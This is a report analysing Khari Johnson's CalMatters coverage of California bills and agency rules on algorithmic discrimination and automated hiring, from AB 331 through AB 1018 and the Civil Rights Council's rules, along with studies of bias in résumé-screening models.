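# Khari Johnson's coverage of California bills on algorithmic discrimination and AI at work

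## Khari Johnson's beat and how a California AI bill becomes law

Khari Johnson is a technology reporter at CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California state government. Since 2024 he has followed the Legislature's attempts to regulate software that scores or ranks people when an employer hires, a landlord picks a tenant or a lender decides on a mortgage. Much of that coverage concerns two families of bills. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from San Ramon, wrote AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018, all on automated decisions about people. The "No Robo Bosses" bills, SB 7 and SB 947, deal with the workplace alone. (AB marks a bill that started in the Assembly, the lower house, and SB one that started in the Senate.)

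### Johnson's career and method

Johnson has written about AI since 2016. He joined the technology site VentureBeat that June and left for WIRED in the spring of 2021, as Roush reported in *Wired hires Johnson to cover artificial intelligence* (2021). CalMatters then hired him as its first technology reporter. The Markup (2024), a newsroom that CalMatters was buying, announced in April 2024 that he had joined CalMatters "at the start of the year." AB 331 had stalled in 2023, before he arrived, so he could only cover it for CalMatters in retrospect. The other four bills went through the Legislature while he was on the beat.

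Johnson is open about his perspective in his CalMatters staff biography, *Khari Johnson*. He writes that he moved from consumer technology stories, "driven by products and profit," to stories about human rights abuses and imbalances of power, and that he aims to tell the stories of people harmed by AI and demand accountability. This probably affects which stories he picks, but it doesn't show whether he reports a bill accurately. His sources are better evidence of that.

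Johnson's August 2025 story for CalMatters is typical of his work. Committees in both houses were about to decide that week on more than half a dozen AI bills, and the main issue was cost. Johnson took his figures from the committee staff's analyses, which estimated that the state would spend at least $600,000 making sure private companies complied with SB 7, and that AB 1018 would cost local agencies, state agencies and the courts hundreds of millions of dollars. He used Digital Democracy, CalMatters' database of donations and votes, to report that the California Federation of Labor Unions, a backer of SB 7, had donated more than $2.1 million to legislators the year before. He also reports the other side's spending. In *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*, published in February 2026, he wrote that Meta had spent $4.6 million on lobbying California officials in a year and had just put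 $65 million into political committees that support pro-AI candidates.

Johnson accompanies the figures with statements from people with a stake in the outcome. In the August story, SB 7's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, promised amendments to lower the cost, including one to remove the process for appealing AI decisions. Peter Leroe-Muñoz, of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, argued that audits, training and potential lawsuits would become "a drag on innovation." Veena Dubal, a researcher whom Johnson introduces as an outspoken critic of AI that harms workers, answered that algorithms already influence people's pay and that taxpayers bear the cost. Johnson usually tells the reader where a source stands. For instance, when he cites a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity, he adds that the group supports AB 1018.

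These quoted views, including Dubal's warning that California should not "continue to concede to big tech companies," belong to Johnson's sources. His own contribution in the August story is mostly factual, and the most useful part is about the state's own software. Nearly 200 agencies had told the California Department of Technology that they used no high-risk automated systems, but Johnson wrote, without attributing it to anyone, that state agencies were using such systems or had used them in the past. He sometimes passes judgment in his own words. He wrote, for example, that the California Privacy Protection Agency "bowed to pressure" from lawmakers, business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom when it voted to weaken its draft rules.

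Johnson was still on the beat on 30 September 2026, Newsom's last day to act on that year's bills. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), published that day, he counted seven wins for the unions out of nine AI bills. He included statements from union presidents and quoted Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente and has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse.

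### The terms, with one example

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads résumés and gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain buys it and interviews only the people who score above 70. The tool is an **automated decision system** (ADS), which is software that issues a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces a human decision about a person. Bauer-Kahan's earlier bills use the term "automated decision tool" instead. Because the definition includes software that only assists a decision, the tool would still count if a recruiter looked at every score and made the final choice.

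The software company is the **developer**, because it built the system, and the supermarket chain is the **deployer**, because it uses the system on people. The distinction determines what duties each has and to whom. Only the developer knows how the tool arrives at a score, and only the deployer knows which applicants it turned away. Whether to hire someone is a **consequential decision**, one that materially affects a person's access to things like work, housing, health care or credit. The list of such decisions varies from bill to bill. SB 947, for example, would not restrict the supermarket's résumé tool, because its ban on relying solely on an ADS covers discipline and firing, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson explained in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

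**Algorithmic discrimination** occurs when an automated system causes worse treatment or worse results for people in a legally protected group. Johnson reported in August 2025 that tests had found résumé software marking applicants down for their race or sex, or for wearing glasses. Penalties for race or sex clearly fit the definition. Wearing glasses is not a protected characteristic, so penalizing it is arbitrary but counts as discrimination only if it falls harder on a protected group, such as older applicants. To detect discrimination, the bills rely on an **impact assessment**, a documented evaluation of a system's purpose, performance and risk of bias. For the résumé tool, that could mean running a large batch of applications through it and comparing the scores of men and women with similar experience.

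An applicant whom the chain turns down has suffered an **adverse outcome**, the phrase the 2026 text of AB 1018 uses for a denial, a loss or materially worse terms. An adverse outcome triggers duties to notify the person and to allow an appeal.

Johnson traces the ideas of notice and appeal to the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released on 4 October 2022. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022) listed five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. Notice and explanation means that people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how it contributed to the result. Human alternatives means that people should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person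 who can quickly consider and remedy a problem. The list doesn't include the word "appeal", but the law firm Perkins Coie summarized the human-alternatives principle as covering anyone who wants to contest an automated decision, which is much the same as an appeal. The Blueprint had no legal force and left it to policymakers to turn its measures into law. Johnson counts Bauer-Kahan among the first lawmakers in the country to try. In September 2025 he wrote for CalMatters (2025) that she had taken the principles in AB 1018 from the Blueprint.

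### Policy committees

Members of the Legislature introduce thousands of bills a year, and each goes first to a policy committee, which considers its merits, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. Some bills go to two policy committees, and both must approve them. Staff publish an analysis before the hearing, where the bill's author presents it and supporters and opponents testify. The committee can pass the bill, pass it with amendments or vote it down. Passage takes a majority of the committee's whole membership, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A bill that the committee declines to send on is "held in committee," which the California State Assembly's *Glossary* defines as a defeat.

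Amendments can start to narrow a bill at this stage. Authors often offer changes themselves to win a vote or quiet an opponent, and they can do so again at every later step.

### The suspense file

A bill that would cost the state money must also pass the appropriations committee of each house. The committee usually places it on the suspense file, which Johnson calls the suspense calendar. Twice a year, each committee goes through its file in one hearing and announces which bills go on to the floor.

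Johnson put the threshold at $50,000, which is the Senate Appropriations Committee's figure for costs to the General Fund, the state's main account. That committee's *Rules of Procedure* set the threshold for special funds at $150,000. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* set it at $150,000 for any fund. SB 7 was before the Assembly committee when Johnson wrote, so the $150,000 threshold applied. The bill's estimated cost was $600,000 or more, so it exceeded the threshold despite Johnson's error.

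He also wrote that roughly two in three bills get from the suspense file to a final floor vote. That is close to the share that left the file that year. In May 2025, the Senate committee held back 29% of 432 bills and the Assembly committee held back 35% of 666 (CalMatters, 2025), so just over two thirds went through. A year later, the committees killed 90 of 332 and 169 of 637 bills, respectively (CalMatters, 2026), so nearly three in four went through. But leaving the file does not guarantee a floor vote. AB 1018 left the Senate's file in August 2025, and the full Senate did not vote on it that year.

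The committee also weakens some of the bills it passes, which a count of killed bills doesn't show. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists results as "Do pass," "Hold in committee" or "Do pass as amended," the last with a few words on the change. Amendments often target the right of private citizens to sue. KALW's *'Suspense files' on chopping block in Sacramento* (2026) reports that a bill against monopolistic behavior made it through the August 2026 hearings only after losing that right. LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices* describes a labeling bill that came out of the August 2025 hearings with a smaller label, a later start date and no private lawsuits.

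Johnson reported that the process happens with little debate and out of public view, and that this "has led some to call it undemocratic and corrupt." He did not name the critics or adopt the charge. The secrecy is well documented. CalMatters reported in 2026 that lawmakers settle the results in private before the hearing, where the decisions are quickly read out. Writing about the spring 2025 round, CalMatters (2025) said that for most bills that die, only lobbyists, lawmakers, a few staff members and the governor's policy team learn exactly why. The public can speak at a bill's first hearing, before it goes on the file, but the Assembly committee's rules allow no testimony when it takes up the file for a vote.

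The file was originally meant to let legislators weigh costly bills together against one budget, which makes more sense than approving them one at a time. Anna Caballero, who then chaired the Senate committee, defended the May 2025 cuts by pointing to the state's deficit. But the chairs seldom give reasons, so an outsider can't tell whether a bill failed because of its cost or because of opposition. For bills as heavily lobbied as these, that is a serious gap in the record, and good reporting can only partly fill it.

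### The floor and the inactive file

On the floor, most bills need a majority of the full house, which is 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly or 21 in the 40-member Senate, so here too an abstention works against the bill. AB 1018 passed the Assembly 50 to 16 in June 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025), and the tracking site FastDemocracy recorded another 13 members as not voting. If the bill's author expects too few votes, they can amend the bill again on the floor or wait.

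A bill that is ready for a vote but waiting is usually on the inactive file. An author can move a bill there, and the leadership may do so in the last weeks of a session to prod authors into taking up their bills promptly, according to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*. In the Assembly, taking a bill off the file requires a day's public notice. BillTrack50 recorded that AB 1018 went onto the Senate's inactive file on 13 September 2025 at the request of Senator Scott Wiener. The bill came off the file on 21 August 2026.

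### The second house

A bill that passes one house must then get through a policy committee, the appropriations committee and a floor vote in the other. Opponents get a second chance to stop it at each stage. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote on the changes, a step called concurrence. An author who dislikes the changes can ask for a conference committee, in which members of both houses try to write a single version.

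A bill that runs out of time in the first year of the two-year session can become a two-year bill and continue in the second. Capitol Weekly's *Glossary of common California government terms, part I* applies the term only to a bill that missed the deadline to leave its first house. Johnson, like Bauer-Kahan, uses it more loosely for AB 1018, which had already passed the Assembly. A bill that misses the deadline in the second year fails, and its author must start again with a new bill.

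### The governor

The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. He normally has 12 days to decide, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, but longer for the many bills that arrive when the Legislature finishes for the year. In 2025 he had until 13 October to act on those. He influences bills well before they reach his desk, because lawmakers would rather negotiate than lose two years' work to a veto. Johnson reported that Bauer-Kahan held AB 1018 over in September 2025 partly to allow more time for talks with Newsom.

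The Legislature has 60 days to override a veto, which takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, but it almost never does. Newsom's veto of SB 7 in October 2025 therefore ended that bill. Its supporters had to pass a new one, SB 947, through both houses, and he signed it on 30 September 2026.

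## Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's three bills on automated decisions

Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on automated decisions each year from 2023 to 2025, and none became law. AB 331 never left the Assembly. AB 2930 and AB 1018 reached the Senate floor but did not get a vote there. The proposal also lost much of its content. All three bills would have required companies to test their software for discrimination, but amendments removed that requirement from AB 1018 in its last two weeks.

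### AB 331 (2023)

AB 331 would have required developers and deployers of automated decision tools to carry out a yearly impact assessment and send it to the state's Civil Rights Department. It covered decisions in areas such as work, housing, education and health care. Deployers would have had to tell people that a tool was in use. If a decision rested solely on the tool's output, they would also have had to offer another process on request, where technically feasible. The bill died in May 2023, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on its suspense file.

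In its later coverage, CalMatters mainly counts AB 331 as the first of Bauer-Kahan's three attempts to regulate automated decisions. The Markup (2025) introduced AB 1018 in March 2025 as her proposal "for the third year in a row," and Johnson wrote that September of her "three years of trying."

### AB 2930 (2024)

The second bill kept the basic design. *Automated decision tools* (2024), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, described a measure that applied to both companies and government. It covered decisions about necessities such as housing, education, employment and health care. The bill then applied to tools that made the decision or were "a controlling factor" in it. Later versions lowered this threshold to a "substantial factor," a change that Consumer Reports welcomed because it brought in any tool capable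 of influencing the result.

CalMatters' *AB 2930*, the bill's page in the Digital Democracy database, reproduces the official digests. The bill would require the developer and the deployer each to assess a tool before its first use and then every year. If an assessment showed a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination, the developer could not offer the tool and the deployer could not use it until they had reduced the risk. People would get notice before the decision and a chance to correct wrong personal data. As in AB 331, they could ask for an alternative if the tool alone made the decision.

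Earlier versions of the bill let the Attorney General, other public attorneys and the Civil Rights Department sue, but the final version of 28 August 2024 let only the department sue. The department had to give a company 45 days' notice to fix the problem before seeking a court order, and the $25,000 penalty applied only to violations that involved discrimination.

The Assembly passed the bill on 21 May 2024, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2930*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists TechEquity Action and Legal Aid at Work among the supporters, and Google and the American Council of Life Insurers among the opponents. Johnson reported for CalMatters in August 2025 that Bauer-Kahan pulled the bill after amendments had limited it to employment. The amended bill no longer covered tenants, patients, students or borrowers. The digest of the final version does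 not mention this limit, which was the biggest change. Senator Thomas Umberg formally requested on 31 August 2024 that the bill be moved to the inactive file.

Johnson also reported that nearly 100 companies opposed the bill. As well as big technology firms, they included the insurer Blue Shield of California, the drug makers Pfizer and Genentech, and the dating app Bumble. The bill would mostly have covered such companies as deployers. Limiting it to employment would not have exempted them, because they all hire people. Johnson does not distinguish opponents of the broad bill from those who still objected to the narrow one.

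### AB 1018 in 2025

AB 1018 returned to the broad approach and extended it. Its September 2025 text covered jobs, housing, education, health care, lending and insurance, as well as utilities, legal services, elections, internet access, and pretrial release and sentencing. Bauer-Kahan had been the sole sponsor of AB 2930, but two outside groups, TechEquity Action and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California, sponsored AB 1018, meaning they formally backed the bill and campaigned for it.

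The new bill differed in requiring only the developer to test the system. For each use it approved, the developer would have to record how accurate it expected the system to be and whether any protected group was likely to fare worse. If so, it would also have to record whether the difference was necessary and whether it had considered alternatives. It would repeat the assessment every year and, from 2030, hire an independent auditor to check its compliance. But the bill did not apply AB 2930's ban on releasing a tool with an unresolved risk to developers. A developer that documented a likely disparity could keep selling the system, as long as it did not break existing civil rights law.

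From January 2027, deployers would have to notify people before and after a decision, let them correct wrong information and hear their appeals. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025) adds that public enforcers could sue developers, deployers or auditors for up to $25,000 per violation. Johnson wrote that a developer that skipped its assessment would face fines "or legal action," but a court would impose the penalty in such an action, and deployers and auditors could face it too.

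The bill won every vote in 2025. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* records votes of 9 to 3, 8 to 3 and 10 to 3 in Assembly committees, and 11 to 2 and 5 to 2 in Senate committees.

Bauer-Kahan told Johnson in August that she had no plan to amend the bill, though she wanted to reduce its costs. The Senate amended it on 5 September, exempting some generative AI, adding other exemptions, shortening how long companies must keep records, and listing factors for judges to weigh when setting penalties. Johnson's September story for CalMatters reported the generative AI exemption and the delay of the audits to 2030. He suggested that the exemption could keep the bill from affecting major AI companies or the state's own generative AI pilot projects. That is plausible, but the exemption is narrower than his phrase "generative AI models" implies. It covers only generative systems that are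 neither intended nor advertised for consequential decisions, so the bill would still cover a chatbot sold for ranking job applicants.

Johnson counted more than 70 opponents. The list that Senate staff verified on 8 September supports his count, with 85 entries, at least one of them a duplicate. It shows broad opposition, including a dozen local chambers of commerce, the California Medical Association, Los Angeles County and the University of California. Johnson reported Samantha Gordon of TechEquity as saying that more lobbyists had tried to kill AB 1018 in the Senate that week than she had seen for any other AI bill. Gordon had a stake in the fight and gave no tally, and the list doesn't show how hard the opponents lobbied.

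According to Johnson, a coalition of hospitals, Kaiser Permanente and the software company Epic Systems argued that the bill would harm patient care and raise costs, partly by forcing developers to hire auditors. TechNet, a lobbying group whose members include Apple and Google, ran a video campaign that called the bill a threat to jobs. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that it would impose costs far outside California. Business groups also disliked the bill's general language. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) argued that the bill, though supposedly about high-risk systems, would also regulate low-risk ones, in every industry and at companies of every size.

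Johnson's story leaves out a more specific objection from lenders. They wrote to the Senate that federal law already requires them to tell rejected borrowers why and to let them dispute the data. They also argued that a right to appeal would add a kind of manual underwriting that mortgage lenders have not regularly used for nearly thirty years. This objection is serious, but it supports an exemption or a lighter rule for lenders and doesn't apply to employers or landlords.

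A policy leader in the state judiciary warned lawmakers that the burden of complying might deprive judges of the software that helps them assess defendants before trial, including tools that score sex offenders and violent felons on their risk of reoffending.

Supporters answered mainly with evidence of harm. In a letter to the Senate, the sponsors cited lending models that turned down Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances, and health care software that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Johnson named the California Nurses Association among the unions in favor, although it isn't among the 57 supporters on the staff's list. Tazamisha Alexander determines eligibility for benefits in Solano County and sits on an SEIU local's board. In the *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) from the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, she argued that software should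 meet the same standard as the people who already have to obey discrimination law.

Johnson's most useful independent source was Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has audited algorithms for discrimination. Raji told him that technology companies and their customers often think discrimination law doesn't apply when software discriminates. She valued the disclosure rule most, because people who don't know that a system rejected them for an apartment can't contest the decision. But she doubted that state agencies had the resources to enforce the bill, and the agencies' own assessments support that doubt. The Civil Rights Department expected to need eight new positions, and the Department of Justice told legislators that it could not do the work within its budget.

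In August 2025, TechEquity, a sponsor of the bill, released a survey of 1,400 California adults. Johnson reported that more of them were concerned about AI than excited, nearly six in ten expected the benefits to go to the wealthy instead of the middle class, and 70% wanted laws to protect people from harm. The answers suggest that the public is open to regulation, but the questions were too broad to show whether voters would want annual impact assessments or accept the expense.

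On 12 September, in the session's final hours, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. Her office said this would allow for talks with interested groups and the governor's staff. Gordon told Johnson that the bill had had a path to passage, but nobody can check that because the full Senate never voted. Johnson correctly reported that the bill stalled in the Senate, while StateScoop (2025) reported that it had failed to advance "in the state assembly."

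### What AB 1018 would have cost

Much of the 2025 argument was about money, and the figures came from the public bodies that would have had to comply. The Senate's floor analysis collected their estimates:

| Body | Estimated cost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Reviewing systems, audits, notices, appeals |
| Judicial Council | Likely hundreds of millions a year | Loss of risk assessment tools |
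| State agencies together | Perhaps hundreds of millions a year | Notices, opt-outs, corrections, appeals |
| University of California's health system | $42 million once, then about $24 million a year | Audits, training, changes to systems |
| State health and human services departments | Low millions to low tens of millions a year | Oversight, staffing, appeals |
| State Water Board | Millions a year | Testing, notices and appeals for many tools |
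| Department of Justice | $2.5 million or less | Enforcement |
| Civil Rights Department | Just over $2 million a year | Enforcement |
| Prisons department | Nothing at first | Reported no automated decision systems |

The three largest figures are also the vaguest, and the analysis introduces each as "unknown." The estimates based on staff counts are a small fraction of their size. Johnson reported the Judicial Council's figure as up to $300 million a year. That figure depended on a prediction that developers, including universities and the state of Virginia, would refuse to adapt the courts' tools to the bill, leaving judges without them. It would presumably have been much lower if the developers had cooperated.

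Some of the estimates were also based on versions of the bill that were out of date by the time of the pause. The estimate for state agencies includes the cost of letting people opt out, a right that was not in the September text. The health departments and the Department of Finance both cited their use of generative AI, but the 5 September amendments exempted much of that use. The Water Board feared that Excel workbooks would count as automated decision systems, but the 2026 text explicitly excludes spreadsheets.

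Bauer-Kahan had a different reason to doubt the estimates. State law required the Department of Technology to inventory state agencies' high-risk automated systems by September 2024. The department reported in May 2025 that none of the nearly 200 agencies used any, a result that only CalMatters covered. Bauer-Kahan told Johnson she was surprised by such high estimates when the state had found so little to regulate.

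The inventory is weak evidence too, because agencies reported on themselves and Johnson disputed their answers. The prisons department shows how a system can go undeclared. It told legislators that it had no platforms it considered automated decision systems, and therefore no immediate costs. It then listed several tools it does use, including COMPAS, which assesses prisoners' needs, and the Static-99R, which it applies to every eligible sex offender before parole. The department added that the cost could be significant if the bill applied to those tools, so its estimate could rise from zero without any change in the software it runs. The inventory also covered only state agencies, so even an accurate count of zero would not have changed the counties' and the courts' estimates, which were two of the three largest.

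Johnson presented both sets of claims and rightly concluded that the cost was "still a big unknown, due to contradictory information from state government agencies." A usable estimate would have needed a list of the systems each body runs, checked against the bill's definition, and neither side had one.

### AB 1018 in 2026

The bill came off the inactive file on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session's last scheduled day. Heavy amendments had removed the impact assessments and audits. A developer only had to give its customers instructions and technical information and keep the paperwork. The deployer's duties to explain a decision afterwards and to allow corrections and appeals applied only if the person had suffered an adverse outcome.

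The bill also stopped covering decisions about utilities, legal services, elections, internet access, pretrial release and sentencing. The last two had been central to the courts' objection. The Orange County Business Council, an opponent, called the changes "meaningful improvements" in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a summary for its members. It stayed opposed even though the most expensive duties had been removed, because the bill would still add state rules and potential lawsuits on top of existing privacy and employment law.

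A second round of amendments on 28 August removed the power to sue from district attorneys, city attorneys, the Civil Rights Department and the Labor Commissioner, leaving the Attorney General as the only enforcer. Under the amended bill, the Attorney General would usually have to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, a requirement that would expire in 2030.

The last action on record for AB 1018 came on 30 August, when the Senate ordered it to third reading, the stage at which a bill can come to a vote. *Assembly Daily Summary* (Sepulveda, 2026), the Assembly's log of the session's closing day, which ran past midnight into 1 September, has no entry for the bill. The Senate passed another of Bauer-Kahan's bills that day, on 3D-printed firearms, by 29 votes to 10. AB 1018 lapsed without a Senate vote when the two-year session ended, and neither the log nor the bill's action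 history gives a reason.

### One rejected applicant under three versions

In the supermarket example, an applicant scores 62 because the tool has misread a two-year job as a two-month one. The chain's cutoff is 70 points, so it rejects her.

**AB 2930, August 2024.** Both the software company and the supermarket would have had to test the tool before using it and every year afterwards. If either found a reasonable risk that the tool marked down women, for example, the supermarket would have had to stop using it until the risk was under control. The applicant would have learned before the decision that a tool was involved. Since the score alone decides who gets an interview, she could have asked for another kind of review, and the supermarket would have had to agree if that was technically feasible. She could also have had the recorded length of her job corrected. The bill's digest mentions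 no right to appeal the rejection.

**AB 1018, September 2025.** Only the software company would test the tool, and an outside auditor would check its work from 2030. The applicant would get much more information. Before the decision, the chain would have to tell her the tool's name and maker, which of her characteristics it measured, where the data came from, which factors were known to weigh heavily, and whether a person would look at the result. A second notice would follow within five days of the decision. She could correct the error and appeal the rejection.

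**AB 1018, August 2026.** Nobody would have to test the tool. The advance notice could be a general statement on the chain's website or an automatic reply to her application, with instructions for finding out more. If the outcome was adverse, she would normally get a further notice within 30 days explaining the role the software played. But the bill exempts the sorting of résumés "based on bona fide occupational qualifications," a phrase it doesn't define. In discrimination law, the phrase covers only the rare cases in which a job requires a person of a particular sex, religion or age. Under that reading, the exemption would hardly ever apply. If the phrase means genuine job requirements, such as two years' experience, the exemption would cover most résumé screening, including this case.

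The exemption does not remove her right to correct the record or to appeal, provided the chain has more than 25 employees. The chain would have 30 business days to review a documented appeal and, if it found the rejection wrong, another 30 days to correct it. The bill does not require a person to conduct the review. The 28 August amendments removed the description of these rights from the advance notice, and the exemption may remove the later notice. So she could have a right to appeal that nobody had to tell her about, which is close to the problem Raji had described a year earlier. If the chain ignored her appeal, she could not sue it under the bill and would have to rely on the Attorney General to act.

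## Agency rules on automated hiring and other automated decisions

While AB 1018 waited in the Senate and Newsom vetoed SB 7, two state agencies finished their own rules. The Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations that the Civil Rights Department enforces, specified how existing job discrimination law applies to software. Its rules took effect on 1 October 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency started with a much broader draft but cut a large part of it, and businesses have until the start of 2027 to comply with the remaining rules on automated decisions. In August 2025, Johnson reported for CalMatters that the council had finalized protections for workers, while the privacy agency had weakened its draft against the wishes of unions and privacy groups.

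### The Civil Rights Council's employment rules

When the California Civil Rights Council (2024) proposed the rules, it said its work had begun with a hearing on algorithms and bias on 30 April 2021. It adopted the final text in March 2025. Members emphasized that they were adapting the Fair Employment and Housing Act, not creating new law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025). The act bars employers from discriminating by race, sex, disability, age, religion and other protected characteristics.

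The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an automated-decision system broadly, as any computation that makes, or helps a person make, a decision about hiring, pay, promotion or another benefit of employment. Its examples include résumé screeners, puzzle games that measure reaction time, software that analyzes a face or voice in an online interview, and tools that aim job advertisements at particular groups. Spreadsheets and databases are exempt as long as they don't make the decision themselves.

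The rules apply to employers with five or more workers, public employers of any size, unions and employment agencies. An employer is liable for discrimination by its agents, meaning anyone who does a job on its behalf that employers traditionally do themselves, such as screening applicants. The agent also counts as an employer, so a rejected applicant may have a claim against both. Johnson reported in 2024 that the draft rules made third-party providers agents, but under the final text a provider's status depends on what it does. A company that scores applicants for a supermarket is probably an agent, but the status of one that only licenses software for the supermarket to run is less clear. Bloomberg Law reported that the council left the extent of developers' liability to the Legislature.

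An applicant can prove discrimination by showing that a protected characteristic was a substantial motivating factor in the rejection, or by showing adverse impact, meaning that a neutral-looking test screens out one group much more than another. To assess adverse impact, the council relies on federal guidelines from 1978. Their rule of thumb is that each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer can still defend the test by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This defense makes the final rules less strict than Johnson's 2024 description of the draft, in which systems with an adverse impact "may not be used at all."

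Either side can cite anti-bias testing or the lack of it. The council said that a test's quality, effectiveness, recency and scope matter, as do its results and the employer's response to them. A recent test with good results would help the employer, but ignoring a problem that a test found could hurt the employer more than not testing at all.

Employers must keep applications, selection criteria and automated-decision data for four years, up from two. The data include the system's inputs and outputs and any data the vendor used to customize it for that employer. Johnson reported that the 2024 draft would have required companies that sell predictive services to employers to keep records for four years. The final text applies the requirement to employers and other covered entities, so it covers a vendor only if the vendor is one of these, for instance as an agent.

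The rules do not require an employer to tell applicants that it uses such a system. Worker advocates asked for that in July 2024, as Bloomberg Law reported in *California AI Hiring Proposal Too Broad, Business Groups Say* (2024), but the council didn't add it. The rules also don't give rejected applicants the right to have a person review the decision or to appeal to the employer, as AB 1018 would have done. The closest requirement is that an employer must assess the individual case before withdrawing a conditional offer because of a criminal conviction, whether or not it used software.

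Testing is also optional, as CalChamber explains in *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*. But a company that skips it gives up evidence it may need later, which is why Bloomberg Government titled its article *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits*. The article also quotes a warning that there may not yet be enough credible outside auditors.

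### How a complaint would work

The tool's mistake about the supermarket applicant's work history doesn't by itself give her a claim, because the rules prohibit discrimination, not error. But suppose the tool also takes off points for employment gaps, and more women than men have them because they stopped work to raise children.

She files a complaint with the Civil Rights Department. Once the supermarket knows of it, it must keep the relevant records until the case and any appeals are over, including the applications of everyone else who wanted the same job. Her lawyer or the department can then compare men's and women's pass rates. If 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women scored above 70, the women's rate is seven-tenths of the men's, below the four-fifths mark. The supermarket would have to show that penalizing gaps is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and its testing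 record would become evidence. If she won, the remedy could include the job and back pay.

All of this depends on her filing. A standard rejection email doesn't mention that software scored her. Even if she suspects it, she can't tell from one rejection whether the tool is biased, because the pattern appears only in the supermarket's data. The department could look for patterns itself by asking employers for their records of applicants' race, sex and national origin, but that takes staff. Lydia X. Z. Brown, founder of the Autistic People of Color Fund, had warned the department in 2021 about harm to disabled applicants. Brown told Johnson that the value of the rules would depend on how the state implemented and enforced them. The lack of notice to applicants makes enforcement harder.

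In a proposed class action filed in 2026, job applicants argue that the company Eightfold AI's evaluations of them count as consumer reports, according to FindLaw. Federal law requires employers to tell applicants before obtaining such a report, so a win could give applicants the notice they now lack when employers use similar tools. The case was still pending in August 2026.

### Tests of bias in hiring software

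Johnson's story on the draft rules, which KQED ran as *Could AI Reject Your Resume?*, cites several kinds of evidence that hiring software discriminates. One is a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission in which the American Civil Liberties Union alleged that screening software from the company Aon discriminated by race and disability. Another is an evaluation that found racial bias in how GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, sorted résumés.

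In an experiment described by ZDNET, the Bloomberg journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti created eight equally qualified résumés, gave them names associated with particular racial and ethnic groups, and had GPT-3.5 rank them 1,000 times with different names. For a financial analyst job, the model put names distinctive of Asian Americans first 32% of the time, compared with 25% if the four groups had been ranked first equally often. Bloomberg concluded that some gaps were large enough to fail the benchmarks for job discrimination, in a passage that FlowingData (2024) quotes. It also acknowledged that the test simplified how recruiters work. Because only the names differed, the experiment is good evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how often employers reject people this way.

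Johnson's later remark about résumé software and glasses described another finding imprecisely. It probably came from his 2024 story, which reported that the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk found that glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background could change personality scores in *video interviews*. Résumés would not normally show any of these. Researchers at New York University did find that the choice of font in a résumé could skew the prediction. The headscarf result matters most under the council's rules because religion is a protected characteristic.

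Academic researchers have found bias with other methods. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 assess résumés under 32 names for ten occupations and found that its ratings followed some stereotypes. Another study, which its researchers described for Brookings, used three language models to rank résumés by how closely they matched a job description. Men's and women's names did equally well in only a minority of the study's 27 tests, which covered nine occupations.

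GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models from three years of releases, each on 24,024 paired job postings, and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between generations. The newer models still carry legal risk for employers, because the law protects every race and both sexes. A bias test of one model is a poor guide to its successor, so the council was sensible to make recency part of the evidence.

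A bias test can also miss disparities if it pools applicants for different jobs. Pymetrics, which sells online games that measure traits such as risk tolerance and processing speed, had pooled all its applicants across employers and jobs and found no disparities large enough to raise legal concerns. A Stanford-led team challenged that conclusion after analyzing 1,746 positions separately, which is closer to how discrimination law works, Fortune (2026) reported. For example, if 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are accepted for one job, and the numbers are reversed for another, the pooled rates are identical although both jobs fail the four-fifths test.

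Mandatory testing isn't enough either. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of hiring tools, and Johnson wrote that researchers from Cornell University and Consumer Reports had found it ineffective. *Null Compliance* (2024), apparently the study he meant, concluded more cautiously that the law's problems made it impossible to know whether it was reducing or increasing discrimination.

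### The privacy agency's narrower rules

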